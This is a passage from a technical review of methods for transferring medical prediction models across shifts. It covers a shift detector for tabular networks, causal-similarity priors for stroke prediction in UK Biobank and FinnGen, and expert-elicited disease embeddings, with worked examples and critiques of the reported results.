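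But a user may not know that a shift is of the wrong kind. The network needs no causal graph and, unlike methods that learn a prior from real source tasks, no choice of source task. It does need a period for each row, which can be any ordered quantity, such as the patient's age group in some of the medical datasets that Helli and colleagues used to choose settings. Given that column, the network returns probabilities whether or not the real shift resembles anything in its simulator, and Nguyen and colleagues argue that nobody can verify the resemblance in advance.

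The output doesn't show which mechanism changed either. In the small example, a doctor would receive a probability for C but wouldn't learn that the arrow from A had weakened, or that A exists. The doctor therefore can't tell from the prediction whether a treatment effect carries over. Related networks trained on simulated SCMs do estimate treatment effects, but according to *Temporal Causal Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Panel Data with Learned Reliability Signals* (2026), earlier ones gave a single number with no assessment of whether to trust it.

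Nguyen and colleagues propose a separate alarm, CALD. It briefly retrains the network's final layers to disagree with the network's original predictions on a batch of unlabelled new rows, while still predicting some labelled source rows correctly. If the new rows resemble the source rows, these two aims conflict, and the loss on the labelled rows stays high. If they differ, the network can often do both, so an unusually low loss triggers the alarm.

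With the threshold set for about 5% false alarms when nothing has changed, CALD on TabPFN caught nearly every batch in four of seven harmful shifts. In the other three, it caught 71% of batches for heart disease, 46% for bird photographs with unusual backgrounds and 19% for tumour images. On TabICL, a rival network, it caught nearly all the tumour batches. CALD also flagged 92% of batches in a hospital readmission dataset where accuracy had gone up.

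CALD uses only the features of the new rows, so Nguyen and colleagues exclude cases where just the relation between features and label changes. If a hospital admits the same kinds of patients as before but they respond differently to a drug, the unlabelled records look the same and CALD cannot detect the change.

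## Pooling diseases with similar causes to predict stroke

Drift-Resilient TabPFN learns its prior from simulated tasks. An analyst with records of many real diseases could learn a prior from those instead, but would have to decide which diseases are relevant to each other. Wharrie and Kaski (2023), in *Causal Similarity-Based Hierarchical Bayesian Models*, propose pooling diseases with similar causes, and tried this on stroke. In an ischaemic stroke something blocks an artery to the brain, and in a haemorrhagic stroke a blood vessel bleeds. High blood pressure contributes to both, but some causes, such as blood lipids, affect the two types differently.

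### A prior with three levels

Between the shared centre θ of the standard learned prior and the parameters φ of each task, Wharrie and Kaski add a level with its own centre for each group c of similar tasks:

```
shared centre:     θ
group centre:      θ_c ~ Normal(θ, σ_θ²)
task parameters:   φ_i ~ Normal(θ_c, σ_c²)      for a task i in group c
```

The earlier made-up example of a treatment that shortens an illness shows what the middle level adds. Each reading of the effect has a standard deviation of 4 days. Suppose the source diseases now fall into two groups. The treatment saves about 6 days in the first and about 0 in the second, give or take half a day in each. A single prior for all of them has its centre at 3 days and a standard deviation of about 3, so it weighs less than two readings. A prior for one group weighs as much as 64 readings. Now take a new disease in which the treatment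 saves 6.5 days:

| Prior | Mean squared error after 4 readings |
| --- | --- |
| None | 4 |
| One prior for all diseases | 3.1 |
| Prior of the right group | 0.24 |
| Prior of the wrong group | 37 |

Grouping diseases helps a lot if a new disease joins the right group and does great harm if it joins the wrong one, so the measure of similarity matters more than it would with a single weak prior.

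In its first form, the method sorted tasks into a fixed number of groups. For stroke, Wharrie and Kaski instead give every disease its own group, made up of the diseases most like it. One round of training for a disease works like this:

1. Start the group's parameters at the shared parameters.
2. Pick the diseases that are most similar to this one, including the disease itself.
3. For each of them, start from the group's parameters and adapt to half of a sample of its patients.
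4. Measure the error on the other half, weight it by the disease's similarity, and adjust the group's parameters to reduce the total.
5. Adjust the shared parameters using the results for all diseases in the round.

If each group contains only the disease itself, the method is essentially ordinary meta-learning. Wharrie and Kaski tuned the average number of similar diseases (between one and six) and how sharply the weights fall with distance, so a model could rely less on an unhelpful distance measure.

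### The patients and the tasks

The training data are the records of 223,756 people aged 40 or over in UK Biobank, a British research cohort. A neural network for sequences takes each person's age, sex and yearly diagnosis and medication codes from before 2011 (534 different codes) and predicts which diseases appear in their records afterwards. Six of the 25 prediction tasks are for types of stroke, and the rest are for related conditions such as type 2 diabetes and high blood pressure.

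The Biobank data contain 2,956 people with an ischaemic stroke but only 396 with a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is bleeding into the space around the brain. The main reason to pool diseases is that a separate model for the rarer type of stroke would have little training data.

The new population was 472,845 people from FinnGen, a Finnish cohort, with one stroke task. Wharrie and Kaski trained the shared parameters only on British patients and then adapted them to a sample of Finnish patients, so the test was not zero-shot.

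### Measuring how alike two diseases are

Each similarity measure represents a disease as a vector and compares two diseases by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The vectors cover only diagnoses, because one measure needs genetic data that do not exist for medications. Cosine ignores the vectors' lengths, so two diseases count as identical even if every risk factor acts three times as strongly on one as on the other.

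The baseline is a chi-square test of whether a diagnosis and the disease occur together more often than expected by chance. It makes no causal assumptions, so two diseases can look alike just because both are common in old age.

The second measure learns a causal graph for each disease from the records, using a method from *DiBS* (2021). As *Trust Your ∇* (2022) explains, DiBS gives each variable i two vectors, u_i and v_i, and computes the probability of an arrow from i to j as:

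```
P(i → j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α · u_i · v_j))
```

DiBS adjusts continuous numbers instead of searching over an enormous number of graphs, and a prior discourages cycles. Wharrie and Kaski used linear equations with normal noise, although a diagnosis is either present or absent. Their records also contain no interventions, so the data may not determine which way an arrow points, as with the two opposite arrows earlier. DiBS can keep many plausible graphs to represent uncertainty, but Wharrie and Kaski kept only one per disease.

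Mendelian randomisation uses genetic inheritance as a natural experiment. Parents pass on genetic variants at random, so a variant that raises LDL cholesterol in effect randomly assigns some people to higher cholesterol from conception. If those people also have more heart attacks, this is evidence that cholesterol causes heart attacks. The estimated effect of cholesterol is the variant's effect on heart attacks divided by its effect on cholesterol. If a variant raises cholesterol by 0.2 units and the log odds of a heart attack by 0.1 (made-up numbers), the estimated effect is a 0.5 increase in log odds per unit of cholesterol.

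Lee, Mann and Stitziel (2024), in *The Uses and Misuses of Mendelian Randomization in Clinical and Translational Science*, list three assumptions of the method. The genetic variant must be strongly associated with the exposure. No factor can influence both the variant and the outcome, an assumption that can fail if the study mixes people of different ancestry. The variant must also affect the outcome only through the exposure. They consider this last assumption very difficult to prove, and their example of a violation is a set of variants for body mass index that also affect cholesterol.

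The exposures in the stroke study are diagnoses. According to *A brief comparison of polygenic risk scores and Mendelian randomisation*, the method estimates the effect of liability to an exposure when that exposure is yes-or-no. Many variants that increase liability to diabetes probably also affect blood pressure, for instance through body weight, so the last assumption is doubtful here.

### Invariant causal prediction on a small example

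The remaining measure is invariant causal prediction, mentioned earlier, which looks for an outcome's direct causes by comparing environments. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) test every set of candidate predictors and keep the sets whose relation to the outcome is the same in every environment. They report only the variables that belong to all the kept sets. The full set of direct causes has the same relation to the outcome in every environment as long as no environment changes the outcome's own mechanism and, in the basic version, no hidden variable affects the outcome.

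Suppose an analyst wants to find the causes of artery damage and has records of blood pressure and clinic visits from two clinics. The true equations, which the analyst does not know, are:

```
blood pressure:   X := U_X         Var(U_X) = 1 in clinic 1, 4 in clinic 2
artery damage:    Y := X + U_Y     Var(U_Y) = 1
clinic visits:    Z := Y + U_Z     Var(U_Z) = 1
```

For each set of predictors, the analyst fits a regression of artery damage in each clinic:

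| Predictors | Clinic 1 | Clinic 2 | Kept? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Unexplained variance 2 | Unexplained variance 5 | No |
| Blood pressure | Slope 1, unexplained variance 1 | The same | Yes |
| Clinic visits | Slope 0.67, unexplained variance 0.67 | Slope 0.83, unexplained variance 0.83 | No |
| Both | Slopes 0.5 and 0.5, unexplained variance 0.5 | The same | Yes |

Blood pressure is the only variable in both sets that pass, so the method correctly reports it as the cause. Clinic visits, an effect of artery damage, pass only in a set with blood pressure, and that set passes because the mechanism that produces visits is the same in both clinics. In *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, Patel (2026) proves that, under two conditions on the environments, the invariant sets are exactly those that contain all the direct causes and nothing downstream of the outcome. The direct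 causes are then the smallest invariant set, but not the only one. These conditions must rule out cases like this one, where a set containing an effect of the outcome passes.

The method rarely reports a false cause. If each test wrongly rejects a set with probability at most α, the set of true causes survives with probability at least 1 − α. When it does, every variable common to all surviving sets is a true cause.

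### What served as environments

The environments in the stroke study were random groups of patients, which differ only by chance. If the two clinics in the example were random halves of a single clinic, all four sets of predictors would pass, including the empty set. No variable belongs to the empty set, so the method would report no causes. Peters and colleagues prove that this happens with high probability when all environments are identical. At the α = 0.1 that Wharrie and Kaski used, a valid test would reject the empty set in at most 10% of cases.

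Their measure still separated the diseases sensibly, placing haemorrhages near other haemorrhages. The random labels are unrelated to the patients, so this separation must come from ordinary associations between diagnoses and disease. When there are many candidate variables, the program can first use boosting, a prediction method, to pick a few good predictors, according to its manual, *Invariant Causal Prediction* (Meinshausen, 2019). Wharrie and Kaski chose this option, with at most ten predictors and at most five in any tested set. The measure may therefore describe which diagnoses jointly predict a disease, whereas chi-square examines one diagnosis at a time. Pre-selection also removes the guarantee about false causes, and Meinshausen describes the version for yes-or-no outcomes as experimental.

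The measure gave no result for strokes that doctors had recorded without specifying the type. Wharrie and Kaski suggest that such a mixed category may have no invariant set of causes. This explanation is unlikely with random groups, because every set is then invariant.

Better environments were available. Peters and colleagues show that an analyst can split observational data into environments using any variable that the outcome does not affect, such as one that precedes it in time. In one example, Meinshausen looks for the causes of earning a college degree and splits people by how far they live from the nearest four-year college. For stroke, an analyst could split patients by age or sex.

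### Results

The table shows AUROC, the same ranking measure as the ROC AUC in the tests of tabular networks. A separate model learns to predict each disease.

| | Cases | Separate model | Ordinary meta-learning | Chi-square | Learned graph | Mendelian randomisation | Invariant prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transient ischaemic attack | 2,446 | 0.672 | 0.679 | 0.689 | 0.688 | 0.688 | 0.687 |
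| Ischaemic stroke | 2,956 | 0.694 | 0.724 | 0.722 | 0.723 | 0.724 | 0.728 |
| Unspecified stroke | 1,122 | 0.704 | 0.720 | 0.731 | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.730 |
| Intracerebral haemorrhage | 656 | 0.682 | 0.695 | 0.704 | 0.702 | 0.705 | 0.716 |
| Subdural or epidural haemorrhage | 392 | 0.720 | 0.707 | 0.732 | 0.727 | 0.730 | 0.736 |
| Subarachnoid haemorrhage | 396 | 0.601 | 0.561 | 0.555 | 0.581 | 0.616 | 0.576 |
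| Stroke in FinnGen | 49,991 | Not reported | 0.738 | 0.750 | 0.754 | 0.764 | 0.767 |

Ordinary meta-learning beat separate models for four stroke types but did worse for two, which is negative transfer. For one of the two, subdural and epidural haemorrhage (bleeding between the skull and the brain), using any of the four similarity measures, including chi-square, raised the score above the separate model's. For the other, subarachnoid haemorrhage, only Mendelian randomisation did so. The other three measures left the score below the separate model's 0.601, and chi-square made it slightly worse than ordinary meta-learning had.

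The improvement from 0.601 to 0.616 is also uncertain. The reported 95% intervals, 0.591 to 0.612 and 0.607 to 0.628, overlap and look too narrow. An AUROC near 0.6 estimated from 396 cases has a sampling error of about ±0.03, even if every case is in the test set. The reported intervals are about a third as wide, probably because they reflect variation between runs rather than chance in which patients had strokes. Comparing models on the same patients cancels some of this sampling error, so the recovery from 0.561 to 0.616 is more credible than the small advantage over a separate model.

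A second score, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures how well a model picks out the few people who will have a stroke. A random ranking scores about the same as the share of people who are cases, which is 0.0018 for subarachnoid haemorrhage. Ordinary meta-learning, the graph measure, Mendelian randomisation and invariant prediction all scored 0.002, so none of these models would be much use for finding patients at risk. The clearest gain was for intracerebral haemorrhage (bleeding within the brain), where the share of cases is 0.003. The score there rose from 0.005 for the separate model to 0.009 with chi-square and 0.013 with invariant prediction.

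### Why haemorrhage suffered

Wharrie and Kaski think that ordinary meta-learning learned one pattern of risk and applied it to every stroke type. Age, sex, a class of blood-pressure drugs and lipid-lowering drugs were the most important features for all six types. When Wharrie and Kaski ranked the features by importance for each type, the correlations between the rankings were 0.89 to 0.96, where 1 means the same order.

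This pattern fits subarachnoid haemorrhage badly. In the Biobank data, it was more common among women (0.22%) than men (0.13%), while ischaemic stroke was more common among men. The separate model associated being female with confident predictions of subarachnoid haemorrhage. Under ordinary meta-learning, the odds of a confident prediction were 1.7 times as high for men as for women, but with Mendelian randomisation they were half as high for men. The feature rankings for transient ischaemic attack, ischaemic stroke and unspecified stroke had correlations above 0.99 with one another, while every correlation that involved a haemorrhage was between 0.48 and 0.64.

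This explanation is plausible, but they examined only the Mendelian model in this way. The neighbours that each measure chose for subarachnoid haemorrhage complicate the story:

| Measure | Two nearest diseases (similarity) | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chi-square | Heart conduction disorders (0.50), heart failure (0.46) | 0.555 |
| Learned graph | Acute pericarditis (0.86), fluid and electrolyte disorders (0.85) | 0.581 |
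| Invariant prediction | Intracerebral haemorrhage (0.55), subdural or epidural haemorrhage (0.33) | 0.576 |
| Mendelian randomisation | Intracerebral haemorrhage (0.33), repeat heart attack (0.31) | 0.616 |

The model that used neighbours from invariant prediction suffered negative transfer, doing worse than one trained on subarachnoid haemorrhage alone, even though a neurologist would probably consider its neighbours more sensible. With fewer than 400 cases, part of the difference between the last two rows may be due to chance.

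### Association against causes

Within UK Biobank, causal measures of disease similarity improved stroke prediction at best slightly more than chi-square, a measure of association. Leaving out subarachnoid haemorrhage, the average AUROC over the other five stroke types was 0.705 for ordinary meta-learning, 0.716 with chi-square, 0.713 with learned graphs, 0.715 with Mendelian randomisation and 0.719 with invariant prediction. Most of the gain came from giving similar diseases more weight, whichever measure was used. Wharrie and Kaski did not test random similarity scores, which would show how much of the gain comes from having extra settings to tune.

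The gap was wider in Finland, where chi-square improved on ordinary meta-learning by 0.012, Mendelian randomisation by 0.026 and invariant prediction by 0.029. On the precision-recall score, chi-square fell slightly below ordinary meta-learning (0.121 against 0.124), while the other three measures scored between 0.129 and 0.139. Causal reasoning would predict a difference of this kind, because which diagnoses occur together depends on who is in a population and how its doctors record illness, while causes should carry over better between populations.

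The evidence for that reading is thin, though, and comes from one task in one new population. Invariant prediction had the best AUROC, but with random environments it was in effect another measure of association. The learned graphs hardly improved on chi-square's AUROC (0.754 against 0.750). The remaining evidence is from Mendelian randomisation, whose interval of 0.754 to 0.775 just overlaps the chi-square interval of 0.746 to 0.756.

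The Finnish scores are higher than most of the British ones, but this does not mean the models transferred unusually well. Nearly a quarter of FinnGen participants are under 40, and UK Biobank has nobody that young, so age alone probably separates future stroke patients from the rest more easily in Finland. Wharrie and Kaski report no model trained only on Finnish data, so their results do not show whether the British records helped. FinnGen has about 17 times as many stroke cases as the largest British stroke task, and a model trained from scratch on FinnGen might do just as well.

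All four measures also require patient records or genetic statistics for a disease to place it among the others. Mäkinen and colleagues address the case where neither exists.

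## Placing a new disease by expert comparison

Even when a rare disease has no records or genetic statistics, a doctor may know something about what causes it. Mäkinen and colleagues ask doctors short questions, such as whether the new disease is more like type 2 diabetes or more like pneumonia. They use the answers to place the disease among the source diseases, and the learner starts from a prior suited to that position.

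### A prior whose centre moves

A task embedding is a short vector that represents a task's mechanisms, so the distance between two vectors represents how much the tasks' mechanisms differ. For a disease, each entry estimates the effect of one other disease on it. The vector for heart attack, for example, has entries for diabetes, high blood pressure, and other diseases. Unlike the markers in a selection diagram, embeddings show how large the difference between two tasks is, though only as a single distance.

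The earlier learned prior gave every task the same centre θ. Here the centre also depends on the embedding z, through a matrix W that turns the embedding into a change in the model's parameters:

```
shared prior:      φ ~ Normal(θ, σ²)
embedding prior:   φ ~ Normal(θ + W z, σ²)
```

Take the earlier example of a treatment that shortens an illness by φ days, with made-up numbers. Suppose embeddings have two entries, the shared centre is 3 days and W is (3, 1), so the centre for a disease at (z₁, z₂) is 3 + 3z₁ + z₂. Four source diseases then get these priors:

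| Source disease | Embedding | Centre of its prior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | (1, 0) | 6 days |
| B | (−1, 0) | 0 days |
| C | (0, 1) | 4 days |
| D | (0, −1) | 2 days |

The stroke method grouped similar diseases together. With an embedding, a disease halfway between A and C gets a centre of 5 days, and nobody has to assign it to a group.

The learner estimates θ and W from the source diseases. W starts at zero, so training begins with the ordinary shared prior and moves the centres apart only if this lowers the error on held-out patients. A penalty keeps W small, and its norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, is capped at 0.5.

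### Asking which disease is closer

To place a new disease, the learner shows the expert two source diseases and asks which one is closer to it. Experts make mistakes, so Mäkinen and colleagues treat each answer as noisy:

```
P(expert answers A) = Φ( distance to B − distance to A )
```

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, which gives 0.5 at zero and 0.84 at one. If the two sources are equally far from the new disease, the expert is guessing. Here is the probability of the answer "A" for some positions the new disease could have:

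| Position of the new disease | Distance to A | Distance to B | Probability of answering "A" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 2 | 98% |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 1.58 | 81% |
| (0, 1) | 1.41 | 1.41 | 50% |
| (−1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2% |
| (4, 0) | 3 | 5 | 98% |

Before the first question, the learner assumes that each entry of the new embedding follows a standard normal distribution, so its best guess is (0, 0). If the expert answers "A", the learner applies Bayes' rule, multiplying the probability of each position by its value in the last column, and the average position moves to about (0.63, 0). The second entry stays at 0 because this question gives no information about whether the disease is closer to C or D.

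The learner picks the question with the highest expected information gain, which is its uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that the expert's noise would still leave if the learner knew the position. Repeating the first question would give "A" again with probability 73%, so the expected gain is only about 0.23 bits. Asking about C and D has an expected gain of about 0.38 bits, so the learner asks that instead. If the answer is "C", the average position becomes (0.63, 0.63), and the prior for the new disease is then centred at about 5.5 days instead of 3.

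The method keeps only this average from the distribution. After two answers, the standard deviation of each entry has fallen only from 1 to 0.78, which gives an uncertainty of about 2.4 days in the centre of the prior, but the prior is computed as though the position were certain. Asking more questions reduces this problem, which Mäkinen and colleagues list as future work.

The last row of the table shows a more serious difficulty. A disease at (4, 0) produces the same answers to this question as one at (1, 0), because the difference between two distances can never exceed the distance between the two sources. For a disease far from all the sources, comparisons give its direction but hardly any information about its distance. The estimated distance then depends mostly on the learner's prior, which pulls the estimate towards the centre. A shared prior also works worst for diseases far from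 the sources.

The noise model also treats each answer as independent, so repeating a question seems to give 0.23 bits of information. But a doctor who wrongly believes that two diseases share a cause will give the same wrong answer every time. *Targeted Causal Elicitation* (Ibrahim, John and colleagues) models the expert's possible biases and estimates them along with the other unknowns.

Reinforcement learning researchers had already used comparisons to place tasks. Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Adaptation from Human Feedback via Preference-Order-Preserving Task Embedding*, adapt an agent to a new task using people's preferences when there is no reward signal. *Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation* also chooses informative questions and tolerates wrong answers. Mäkinen and colleagues add an embedding meant to represent causes.

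### A bound on the difference between two priors

They prove a bound on how much the choice of embedding can matter. Write R̄(z) for the average loss on the new disease when the parameters come straight from the prior at z, before any adaptation. Assume that the loss on one patient lies between 0 and M. Two priors can then differ in average loss by at most M times their total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that they give to the same event. Pinsker's inequality bounds this distance by the square root of half the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how different two distributions are. For two normal distributions of equal width, the divergence has a simple formula:

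```
KL  =  ‖W(z₁ − z₂)‖² / (2σ²)

|R̄(z₁) − R̄(z₂)|  ≤  M √(KL / 2)
                  =  M ‖W(z₁ − z₂)‖ / (2σ)
                  ≤  M ‖W‖ ‖z₁ − z₂‖ / (2σ)
```

Now let z₁ be the embedding ẑ that the expert's answers produce, and let z₂ be the average z̄ of the source embeddings, which gives the shared prior. The distance between them is at most the sum of three errors:

```
|R̄(ẑ) − R̄(z̄)|  ≤  M ‖W‖ / (2σ) × (ε_expert + ε_causal + ε_OOD)
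```

- ε_OOD ("out of distribution") is the distance from the average source to the new disease's true position.
- ε_causal is the distance from the true position to where causal discovery would put the disease.
- ε_expert is the distance from there to where the expert's answers put it.

Mäkinen and colleagues call the left side the prior mismatch and treat a small value as good. But it compares the embedding prior only with the shared prior, so it doesn't measure how well either fits the truth. If the expert's answers always put the new disease exactly at the average source, the two priors are identical and the mismatch is zero, however badly they fit.

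The first half of the proof gives a more useful result. Taking z₂ to be the true position instead of the average gives:

```
|R̄(ẑ) − R̄(z)|  ≤  M ‖W‖ / (2σ) × (ε_expert + ε_causal)
```

This bounds the cost of putting the disease in the wrong place, and it no longer depends on how unusual the disease is.

Neither version of the bound is useful at the settings of the experiments. In the simulations, the width σ was 0.05 and the norm of W could be as high as 0.5. With a loss of at most 1, the bound is then 5 times the distance between the embeddings. It exceeds 1 once they are more than 0.2 apart, which makes it uninformative, because two losses between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1. The simulated targets lay 0.1, 1, 2, 3 and 4 from the centre, so the bound would be informative only for the nearest one. Moreover, the network minimises log loss, which has no upper limit.

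A sharper inequality would not help much. Embeddings that are 1 apart can have prior centres 0.5 apart, ten times the width of each prior, so the priors barely overlap. In the disease experiment, tuning could widen the prior to 0.2, which raises the informative range to 0.8. But even the closest target disease was 1.42 from the average source by the invariant prediction measure.

### When the embedding prior beats the shared one

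A second theorem compares the two priors after adaptation to target data. The proof needs three assumptions:

1. The best parameters for the new disease are exactly θ + Wz, where z is its true embedding.
2. Adaptation leaves between κ₀ and κ times the starting distance from the best parameters, whichever prior it starts from.
3. The loss rises with distance from the best parameters.

The shared prior starts at θ, so it is ‖Wz‖ away from the best parameters. The embedding prior is ‖W(ẑ − z)‖ away. It is certain to finish closer if its worst case beats the shared prior's best case:

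```
κ ‖W(ẑ − z)‖  ≤  κ₀ ‖Wz‖
```

If W stretches all directions by similar amounts, this becomes a condition on the embeddings alone. The error in placing the disease must be less than a fraction κ₀/κ of the disease's distance from the average source. (If W stretches some directions three times as much as others, the fraction could be three times smaller.)

Suppose the new disease's true position in the earlier example is (1, 1), so the treatment saves 7 days. The shared prior starts 4 days off, and the prior from the two expert answers starts 1.5 days off. If adaptation leaves 40% to 80% of the starting error, the shared prior ends 1.6 to 3.2 days off and the expert-based prior ends 0.6 to 1.2 days off, so the expert's answers help throughout this range.

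Now suppose the true position is (0.2, 0.1), where the best value is 3.7 days. The shared prior is off by only 0.7 days, but the same two answers, which are quite likely for such a disease, would put the centre at 5.5 days, which is off by 1.8. When a disease resembles the average source, placement therefore has to be more accurate to improve on the shared prior, and there is less to gain from it.

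The theorem depends mainly on the assumption that the best value of every weight in a neural network is a linear function of a vector of a few numbers. That assumption can fail, because two diseases can have the same causes and still respond differently to a treatment or present differently in the records. If the treatment in fact does nothing for the disease at (1, 1), the shared prior starts 3 days off and the embedding prior starts 5.5 days off. With a perfect expert, the embedding prior would start 7 days off. The theorem excludes such cases by assumption, so it cannot show that causal similarity is the right kind of similarity for transfer.

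### Simulated tasks

The simulations had 20 source tasks and 5 target tasks, with 500 cases per task. Ten features predict a yes-or-no label, and four of them cause it. Each task has an embedding of four numbers, and the strength of each cause is a linear function of the embedding plus a little noise, so the data nearly satisfy the theorem's assumption by design. The target tasks lie in one direction from the centre, at distances of 0.1, 1, 2, 3 and 4.

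The label causes a tenth feature. The link between them is moderate in the source tasks and weakens as the targets get more distant, disappearing at a distance of 4. A model that relies on this feature does well on nearby targets and worse on distant ones.

In the first experiment, the learner received the true embedding of every task. Its AUROC stayed fairly stable at all distances, and it had a lower log loss than a network trained on the target alone. The shared prior and a version whose embeddings came from correlations both got worse with distance and showed increasing negative transfer, although the correlation-based version was the best of the three on the nearest target, where the fading feature was still useful. The experiment confirms that the method works when the embedding is exactly right and the best parameters depend on it.

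Only the last two targets are really outside the range of the sources. Source embeddings are random draws with a standard deviation of 0.8 per entry, so about 18% lie at a distance of more than 2 from the centre, but fewer than 1% at more than 3.

The second experiment used a simulated expert that chose correctly 84% of the time when one source was closer than the other by 0.5. Mäkinen and colleagues also added noise to the source embeddings. With 20 questions out of 190 possible pairs, the method did nearly as well as with the true embeddings at every distance. Choosing questions by how informative they were reduced the placement error faster than choosing them at random, except for nearby targets, where the starting guess was already good.

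However, deep kernel transfer, a standard method that uses neither embeddings nor an expert, also performed strongly at every distance in this setting. It learns from the source tasks how to measure similarity between cases, then predicts a new case from similar ones. Mäkinen and colleagues attribute its success to the small number of features.

A further test added noise by rotating the true embeddings without changing their length. Performance held up under moderate noise, which can displace an embedding by at most about half its length, but began to fall under heavier noise, which can displace it by up to nine tenths. This is roughly what the theorem's condition predicts.

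### Four target diseases from UK Biobank

The test on real data used 220,571 people from UK Biobank, the same British cohort as the stroke study. The network predicted who would get a disease after 2011 from age, sex, lifestyle, 23 blood measurements, and yearly diagnosis and medication codes. The nine source diseases were type 2 diabetes, high blood pressure, angina, chronic ischaemic heart disease, atrial fibrillation, ischaemic stroke, pneumonia, bronchitis and emphysema. The four target diseases were heart attack, transient ischaemic attack, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) and asthma.

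Most of the target diseases have a close relative among the source diseases. Emphysema is a form of COPD, angina and chronic ischaemic heart disease arise from the same narrowed arteries as most heart attacks, and a transient ischaemic attack is a brief version of an ischaemic stroke. A doctor could place these diseases easily, so they are a weak test of a method intended for unfamiliar ones.

Each disease's embedding came from one of three measures used for stroke: chi-square association, Mendelian randomisation or invariant causal prediction. The expert was again simulated. An "oracle" version skipped the questions and used the embedding that the expert's answers were based on. These are the AUROC scores with embeddings from invariant prediction, which gave the best results overall:

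| | COPD | Asthma | Transient ischaemic attack | Heart attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cases | 5,850 | 4,318 | 2,399 | 3,941 |
| Distance from the average source | 3.39 | 2.61 | 1.93 | 1.42 |
| No transfer | 0.791 | 0.587 | 0.646 | 0.704 |
| Deep kernel transfer | 0.809 | 0.601 | 0.652 | 0.695 |
| Placed by expert | 0.820 | 0.620 | 0.655 | 0.693 |
| Placed by oracle | 0.816 | 0.622 | 0.673 | 0.714 |

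Expert placement helped with the two lung diseases, where it beat no transfer by about 0.03. It helped little with transient ischaemic attack and did worse than no transfer on heart attack. The lung diseases are also the furthest from the average source, which fits the theorem's condition. But deep kernel transfer, which uses no embedding, shows nearly the same pattern of gains (+0.018, +0.014, +0.006 and −0.009), so the lung diseases may benefit more from any kind of transfer.

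For heart attack, expert placement caused negative transfer with all three kinds of embedding:

| Heart attack | Placed by expert | Placed by oracle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chi-square | 0.690 | 0.705 |
| Invariant prediction | 0.693 | 0.714 |
| Mendelian randomisation | 0.677 | 0.711 |

The score was 0.704 without transfer and 0.701 with the shared prior. The oracle scores show that the embeddings contained some useful information. The simulated expert used the same embeddings and rarely erred unless two sources were almost equally close, so the loss must come mostly from turning comparisons into a position. Part of that loss may occur because comparisons carry little information about distance.

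The oracle's gains are also small. With 3,941 cases, each score has a sampling error of at least ±0.007, so a gain of 0.010 is not much, even when the scores are compared on the same patients.

The other baselines were closer than the first table suggests. For COPD, Wizwand's *Disease Prediction on UKBB Task J44 (out-of-distribution)* (2026), a public listing of the benchmark's scores, lists the shared prior at 0.797, above no transfer but well below expert placement. For transient ischaemic attack, Wizwand's *Disease Prediction on UKBB Task G45 (out-of-distribution)* (2026) lists the shared prior at 0.670 and MAML at 0.667. Both scored higher than the expert's placement by invariant prediction (0.655), and neither needs an expert. The stroke study's separate model for this disease, which used the same cohort but different features, scored 0.672, almost the same as the best score here.

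The results are similar on the paper's second score, the area under the precision-recall curve. Mäkinen and colleagues write that causal methods consistently beat the baselines across all tasks on their additional scores. For COPD, expert placement with invariant prediction did raise the score from 0.099 to 0.119, though deep kernel transfer reached 0.117. For transient ischaemic attack, the shared prior scored 0.021, equal to the best oracle, while the expert placements scored between 0.017 and 0.020.

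Chi-square embeddings were the least reliable. For COPD, one of the two chi-square placements scored 0.815 and the other 0.730, far below no transfer. For transient ischaemic attack, the scores were 0.671 and 0.631. The lower score is probably the expert's in both cases, because on the precision-recall score the chi-square oracle did best for COPD and scored higher than the chi-square expert for transient ischaemic attack. Scale may be the reason. The chi-square vectors of the target diseases lie about 29,000 units from the average source, but the learner's prior puts most entries of a new embedding between −2 and 2. Unless the vectors are rescaled, no plausible number of answers can move the estimate far enough.

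Mendelian randomisation did well in the stroke study but poorly here. Its embeddings put heart attack further from the sources than any other target, although several sources are known risk factors for it. Mäkinen and colleagues suggest that these embeddings reflect the strength of the available genetic evidence more than clinical similarity. They accepted genetic variants at a threshold of p < 10⁻⁵, much more lenient than the usual 5 × 10⁻⁸, which lets in more weak variants.

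### What invariant prediction measured

The measure that did best is called causal, but its environments were two random halves of the cohort. As in the stroke study, the halves differ only by chance, so a valid test accepts most sets of predictors.

The way the embedding uses the accepted sets makes this worse. Mäkinen and colleagues average each predictor's regression coefficient over the accepted sets. In the earlier example, blood pressure causes artery damage, which leads to clinic visits. If the two environments are random halves of clinic 1, every set passes, and the regressions give:

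| Accepted set | Coefficient of blood pressure | Coefficient of clinic visits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blood pressure | 1 | |
| Clinic visits | | 0.67 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.58 |

The effect gets almost as much weight as the cause. In the UK Biobank data, all the predictors date from before 2011, so a later diagnosis cannot have caused them. But they can be early signs of a still undiagnosed disease, or share a hidden cause with it, such as smoking. The embedding is therefore close to an average of ordinary regression coefficients.

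The measure still has some use, since it places cardiovascular diseases near metabolic ones and groups the respiratory diseases together. But the table mainly compares two measures of association, so it offers little evidence that causal embeddings transfer better than correlational ones.

### What the method had already seen of the targets

The method is for cases where target data are scarce, and the expert is supposed to answer from knowledge of mechanisms, without seeing any records. The UK Biobank experiment, however, used records of the target diseases at several points.

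The simulated expert computed its answers from a reference dataset that included the target diseases. For heart attack, it used the embedding that invariant prediction had calculated from people who had heart attacks. This embedding roughly lists how strongly each earlier diagnosis predicts heart attack, which is much of what the network has to learn. The oracle put this list directly into the prior, while the expert's comparisons supplied a rougher version of it.

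Mäkinen and colleagues also tuned the settings of every method, such as the width of the prior, on the average validation score across the four target diseases, with 50 rounds per method. This treats the methods equally, but a hospital facing a new disease has no validation score to tune on. It would have to tune on source diseases instead, for instance by holding out each of the nine in turn and treating it as new.

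Finally, the network adapted to a sample of target patients before the test. This few-shot transfer could have corrected a bad prior, so the scores do not show how well the expert's placement would work with no target patients, which is when a placement matters most.

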